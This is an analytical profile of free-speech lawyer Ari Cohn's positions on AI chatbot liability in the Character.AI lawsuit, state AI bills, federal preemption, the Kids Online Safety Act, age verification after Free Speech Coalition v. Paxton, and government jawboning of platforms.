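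Cohn's comparison with live performers has the same problem. He wrote that talking to an impersonator dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character would be protected. But Garcia alleged that the chatbots had highly sexual conversations with her son, and Bergman said an adult who behaved that way toward a minor would face criminal charges. Classifying the chatbots' output as speech might therefore defeat a claim about romantic or gloomy dialogue without defeating one about sexual exploitation.

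The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objects more broadly to comparing chatbots with libraries and bookstores, because a chatbot can adapt what it says to encourage a particular child to fall in love with it and hide things from his parents. Cohn's brief treats interactivity as nothing new and cites the Supreme Court's protection of video games. That precedent helps him, but a game with a fixed script is a poor analogy for a system that composes new replies to a lonely teenager for months.

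Conway never considered the brief. Cohn said on the podcast in July that she had refused all the amicus briefs on the appeal request as unhelpful to the court. He acknowledged that such briefs are very uncommon at that stage.

The case ended without a ruling from an appeals court. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a January 7, 2026 filing showed Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Cohn had told WORLD that he doubted Garcia's chances, but the case settled before that prediction could be tested.

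### State AI bills

In the March 2025 episode, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said about 800 AI bills had been introduced that year, the vast majority in the states.

Much of FIRE's response came from Cohn's colleague John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel on AI and free expression, who testified on the subject to Kentucky legislators in January 2026. Other FIRE statements have no named author, so they reflect the organization's position while Cohn worked there, but not necessarily his own.

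Coleman explained the objection to compelled labels in FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. Washington's HB 1170 would have required AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a tool that detects it. The government may require some factual disclosures in commerce, such as meat's country of origin. Coleman argued that this power doesn't extend to requiring a label on nearly all AI-generated media, whatever its content. He also expected dishonest users to evade the rule, and people to trust their fakes more because they had no label.

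Cohn had already criticized AI labels on political ads in his 2023 testimony. In March 2025 he gave the example of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, who had used AI to call residents in his own voice in languages he didn't speak. Critics called this misleading, but Cohn considered it harmless because he thought the sense of inclusion mattered far more than any false belief that Adams spoke many languages. This is a good argument against a ban, but Adams could still have made the calls under a labeling requirement.

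FIRE's objections to chatbot rules are closer to the issue in *Garcia*. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) criticizes proposals that would stop developers from training chatbots to give "emotional support", arguing that the government would be regulating the tone and content of answers. It also opposes age checks and blanket warnings that the user is talking to AI. A Minnesota bill would have banned minors from "recreational" chatbots.

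FIRE also objected to California's SB 243 while it was a bill, because it targeted "rewarding" chat features without defining them. Governor Newsom signed a chatbot law in October 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, the law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit the sexually explicit content that minors see. Those duties are much more specific than a ban on emotional support, so FIRE's general objection is weaker against them.

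Some bills would make developers liable for "algorithmic discrimination", including an early version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act that FIRE opposed. On the July podcast, Cohn predicted that developers would protect themselves by removing anything that might seem to have a discriminatory effect, such as crime statistics that differ between groups. He said the system would then produce conclusions based on incomplete information, and feeding those conclusions back into it would make the errors worse.

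Developers do have this incentive, but Cohn gave no example of one who had acted on it. His worry also applies much better to a chatbot that answers questions than to software that screens job applicants, where the law is concerned with who gets hired.

FIRE's usual alternative to new AI laws is enforcing existing ones. In opposing Connecticut's SB 2, it noted that the state's anti-discrimination laws could already apply to AI in housing, employment and banking. *Garcia* shows the limits of this advice, because the plaintiff did use existing law and Cohn argued that the First Amendment was an obstacle to her claims. His position is consistent if "existing law" means fraud, defamation and similar exceptions to First Amendment protection that courts have long recognized. But the advice offers little to a family that says a company carelessly built a chatbot that harmed their child.

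### The moratorium and federal preemption

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215–214 to pass a Republican budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, and President Trump signed the bill without it.

Cohn discussed the defeat on the podcast that month with Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom. Barthold thought ten years was too long but in general supported keeping states from regulating AI outputs and training. Cohn was more ambivalent and neither endorsed the moratorium nor said he regretted its defeat. The host, Nico Perrino, didn't know whether FIRE had taken a position.

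Cohn did accept the main argument for the moratorium, which is that a company facing 50 sets of rules may follow the strictest. That would let California or New York set AI policy for the country. Large companies could afford to build different versions for different states, but small ones would have to offer everyone the most restricted product.

Cohn said it was unusual for the federal government to block state rules without creating any of its own, and he didn't trust the current Congress to write sensible ones. He thought Section 230 had become so unpopular with both parties that legislators might do the opposite for AI. In March he had described himself as "of many minds" and said his nightmare was a law, state or federal, "just good enough to make challenging it very difficult."

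Cohn did not resolve the tension between these fears. Preemption would prevent 50 conflicting state laws, but a bad federal law would apply everywhere. A moratorium with no federal rules would avoid both problems for a while, but people would have only older laws to rely on.

Trump returned to preemption in late 2025 with an executive order. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) explains that the order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, particularly those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or require disclosures that violate the First Amendment. In LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, policy researchers said the administration could not restrict the states this way without Congress.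 The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, argued that the order would make it harder to protect people from AI-enabled fraud and other harms.

Cohn has made no known public comment on the order or on federal preemption since July 2025. The order's targets overlap with his complaints about discrimination bills and compelled labels. But it also calls for federal officials to judge which AI outputs are truthful, and in his *Garcia* brief, Cohn warned at length about giving government that kind of influence over what AI can tell people.

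Cohn has taken no known public position on catastrophic AI risk or on laws that would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against it. He came closest in March 2025, when he said during a discussion of state and federal AI rules that lawmakers should stop trying to anticipate problems before they know the problems exist. He did not say whether he would apply that to an irreversible disaster.

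## Return to TechFreedom in 2026, and his posts, newsletter and podcasts

Cohn was still at FIRE in March 2026, when he filed his brief on California's deepfake law. TechFreedom announced his "triumphant return" in a newsletter issue that also reported a May 29 brief, so the announcement came no earlier than that date. By August 5 he was again its Free Speech Counsel, the title he had held from 2021.

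TechFreedom wrote that Cohn would strengthen its work on Section 230, content moderation and child online safety, and help it respond to new threats to free speech. In the same issue, it announced that it had promoted one of his colleagues to be its first AI Policy Counsel, which suggests that AI is a smaller part of his job than it was at FIRE. Cohn has given no known public reason for leaving FIRE.

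TechFreedom's August newsletter, *Why Section 230 Protects Algorithms*, fits that division of labor. Other staff told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it isn't allowed to police the bias or accuracy of AI answers, and argued in a New York case that websites keep their Section 230 protection when they use algorithms. Cohn contributed a statement on a child safety bill, which is his main known publication at TechFreedom since he returned. TechFreedom (2026) also opposed the Federal Communications Commission's review of ABC's broadcast licenses and its "equal time" crackdown on the talk show *The View*. Cohn had criticized the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, while at FIRE, but it isn't known whether he worked on these filings.

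### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. The Senate version would make platforms turn on their strongest privacy settings by default, give parents more control and submit to independent audits. It would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The harms listed in the bill the sponsors reintroduced in 2025 included compulsive use, drug sales, sexual exploitation, eating disorders and depression.

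Cohn had opposed KOSA during his first period at TechFreedom. In *Kids Online Safety Act Remains a Threat to Minors and Free Speech*, TechFreedom's response to the bill's 2023 version, he dismissed the sponsors' changes as "superficial revisions". He criticized the bill again in TechFreedom's *KOSA Still Violates the First Amendment, Undermines the Well-Being of Minors* on August 5, 2026, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to consider it.

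He objected first to the duty of care, which he described as a duty to protect people from "subjective, unknowable reactions" to lawful speech. He wrote that courts had refused for decades to impose such a duty, and he had relied on the same line of cases in *Garcia*. The same post about dieting might encourage one teenager to starve herself and help another to recover, so a service that is liable for the first reaction has a reason to remove the post for both.

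"Unknowable" goes too far, though, because a company can learn something about harm across millions of users even if it can't predict how one of them will react. Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote the bill after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Facebook's internal research, which had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for some teenage girls. The extent of the harm is still disputed. In June 2026, TechFreedom (2026) and thirteen scholars of youth mental health and technology told a federal appeals court that the evidence did not support the claims about social media.

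Cohn next argued that KOSA would lead to age verification, which requires users to prove their age before they can reach a site or some of its content. A service can't give minors special protection without knowing which users are minors. Children can lie about their birthdays, so he expects services to demand proof from everyone. Adults would then have to identify themselves before they could speak, and he warned that the government could use this "papers please" system to retaliate against people whose ideas it dislikes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also argued in August that KOSA would push platforms toward age checks.

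Earlier versions of the bill stated that nothing in it required age verification, so TechFreedom calls the mandate "de facto". A service would have little reason to check every user's age if it had to act only on what it already knew, but checking everyone would be the cautious choice if it could be liable for failing to recognize a child.

Finally, Cohn argued that KOSA would give the FTC a "ready-made tool" for coercing platforms into removing speech. The agency's recent conduct gives some basis for this worry. In June 2025 it let the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic merge on the condition that they not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, raised a similar concern in his *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026). He said the law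 "could be weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and accused the FTC of targeting transgender children. But he offered to keep working with the sponsors, while Cohn wanted the committee to kill the bill.

KOSA's sponsors generally reply that the bill regulates products, though they did not answer Cohn by name. In Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), they said the duty of care would protect children from "online predators, addictive algorithms, and harmful product design". Blackburn had argued in *Big Tech Won't Protect Our Kids. Congress Must* that minors deserve the same protection online that the law requires every other industry to provide. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025, they said it would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over content or speech.

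Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the most concrete example when she described young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Cohn does not answer this in his statement. Drug sales are not protected speech, and a platform could stop strangers from messaging children without judging anyone's opinions.

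His objection is much stronger for eating disorders and depression. An endless feed of cooking videos may keep a child up too late, but it probably won't give her an eating disorder. To decide whether a feed contributed to one, a regulator would have to judge its content. Cohn would have been more persuasive if he had separated these duties instead of condemning the whole bill.

The committee approved KOSA by voice vote on the day Cohn issued his statement. The House had passed its own version on June 29 by 267–117, according to Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law*. It left out the duty of care, an omission Blackburn and Blumenthal called unacceptable. In August, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to combine the Senate bill with federal preemption, about which Cohn had mixed views while at FIRE.

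The House package would resolve Cohn's complaint about the duty of care but not the one about age checks, because it would require age checks for websites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors. The Supreme Court had already upheld a similar Texas rule.

### What *Paxton* changed

Texas's HB 1181 requires pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults. The Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 on June 27, 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. TechFreedom (2025) responded under the headline "Supreme Court Ignores First Amendment, Upholds Age Verification Law". In July, Cohn, then at FIRE, discussed on its podcast what might come next.

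Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes checking ages. He accepted that adults have a right to see much of that material, but found no right to see it without first proving their age. He treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

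The ruling weakens one of Cohn's arguments, because he can no longer assume that a law is at serious risk of being struck down just because it makes adults identify themselves before they read something lawful.

But KOSA covers social media, video games, messaging and streaming, where most of the speech is lawful for minors as well as adults. Thomas's reasoning depended on material that minors have no right to see, so it doesn't easily extend to a site where they discuss homework, religion or politics. Cohn didn't mention *Paxton* in his KOSA statement, but his colleague Corbin Barthold made this argument in TechFreedom's announcement of a brief against a Mississippi law that requires age checks and parental consent on social media. Barthold accused the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, of a "category error" for relying on *Paxton*. He thought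 the better precedent was *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine read the cases the same way. Their *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026) says that laws restricting access to fully protected speech, or imposing duties of care on platforms that carry it, have consistently failed in court. The firm brought many of the lawsuits against these laws, so it has an interest in the claim.

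A law can take effect even if courts eventually strike it down. The Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce its law during the litigation, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to intervene, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit later did the same for a Texas law on app stores, according to Techdirt's *In NetChoice V. Murrill, The Copia Institute Asks The Fifth Circuit*. The next test is a Louisiana law that requires age verification and parental consent on social media. A district judge ruled against it, and Barthold (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae TechFreedom in Support of Appellee and Affirmance*, asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold that decision. If Louisiana wins, Cohn's distinction between pornography and social media will be much harder to defend.

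The distinction also depends on how courts define obscenity. In May 2025 Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to create a broader national definition. Cohn wrote on Bluesky that Lee "can't just wave a magic wand and change the definition of obscenity", and that the bill was "a loaded gun" aimed at LGBT expression as well as pornography. He was right that Congress can't override the Supreme Court's constitutional test, although it can pass a law that invites the Court to revise it. After *Paxton*, decided a month later, a broader definition of what is obscene for minors would allow more age checks.

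### Jawboning

Laws like KOSA give officials formal power over platforms, but officials can also informally pressure private companies to suppress or carry speech, a practice called jawboning. Cohn wrote about it in a July 2023 Techdirt essay, *Republican AGs Decide That Coercive Jawboning Is Good, Actually*.

On July 4 of that year, a federal judge in Louisiana had ruled that Biden administration officials probably violated the First Amendment in their discussions with social media companies about content moderation. Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, who had taken over the case from his predecessor, celebrated the ruling. The same week, he and six other Republican attorneys general sent Target a letter suggesting that its Pride merchandise might be obscene or harmful to minors. The Cato Institute cited Cohn's point that a federal court was vanishingly unlikely to agree.

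The letter looks like jawboning because its legal theory is weak. An attorney general may warn a company that it is breaking the law, but when the law clearly doesn't apply, the warning works mainly because the company would rather stop selling a shirt than fight seven states.

Cohn accused the seven of hypocrisy without endorsing the ruling that Bailey was celebrating. He called the ruling "a very mixed bag" and set it aside as outside the scope of his essay. That kept the essay focused, but it left out the harder question of which of the Biden administration's contacts he thought were coercive. The Supreme Court didn't settle which contacts were coercive either. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it threw out the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously held that officials may criticize speech and try to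 persuade, but may not coerce private companies into punishing it. That rule could well apply to the Target letter.

All seven of the essay's targets were Republicans, so on its own it is weak evidence that Cohn holds both parties to one standard. His legal work is stronger evidence, because he wrote a brief against deepfake laws signed by Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and has opposed bills with sponsors from both parties, including KOSA and Klobuchar's S. 2770.

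### Posts, newsletter and podcasts

Cohn posts on X as @AriCohn and on Bluesky. His Bluesky posts from May 2025 are mostly about the Trump administration and its allies. After the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker said that border officers had questioned him about his politics, Cohn wrote that law enforcement should never detain a US citizen over protected speech. He then called the immigration and border agencies the "enemies domestic" that federal officials swear to resist. His first statement is precise and easy to defend, but the second applies to tens of thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Piker.

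Another post from that month appears to mock Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who had said he would block Justice Department nominees until the administration answered questions about a jet that Qatar was offering the president. Cohn asked whether the senator would let the "truly breathtaking politicization" of the department go unchallenged once the public knew the truth about the deal. "What a weird thing to admit," he added. But Cohn was objecting to a tactic, and he plainly shared Schumer's low opinion of the department.

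He started his Substack newsletter, *Platforms & Polemics*, on April 11, 2023, promising "semi-coherent rambling" about the First Amendment, technology policy and terrible ideas. Early issues ridiculed Montana's TikTok ban and Utah's defense of its social media law, both the work of Republican officials. In another issue, he asked whether the bar should investigate Stanford law students who had heckled Judge Kyle Duncan, a Trump appointee, and warned in the subtitle, "Be careful what you wish for." Cohn had argued against heckling in an earlier FIRE article, *Shouting down speakers doesn't work*, but he was wary of letting officials who license lawyers punish students for incivility.

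The jokes and insults carry over into his official statements. He called KOSA a "constitutional fiasco" in a release meant for reporters and senators. This style makes him quotable, but he tends to leave out facts that are awkward for him, such as *Paxton* or the drug dealers on Snapchat.

Cohn is more careful on podcasts. When discussing the AI moratorium on FIRE's July 2025 episode, which ran for more than an hour, he granted the other side's main argument and admitted his own doubts.
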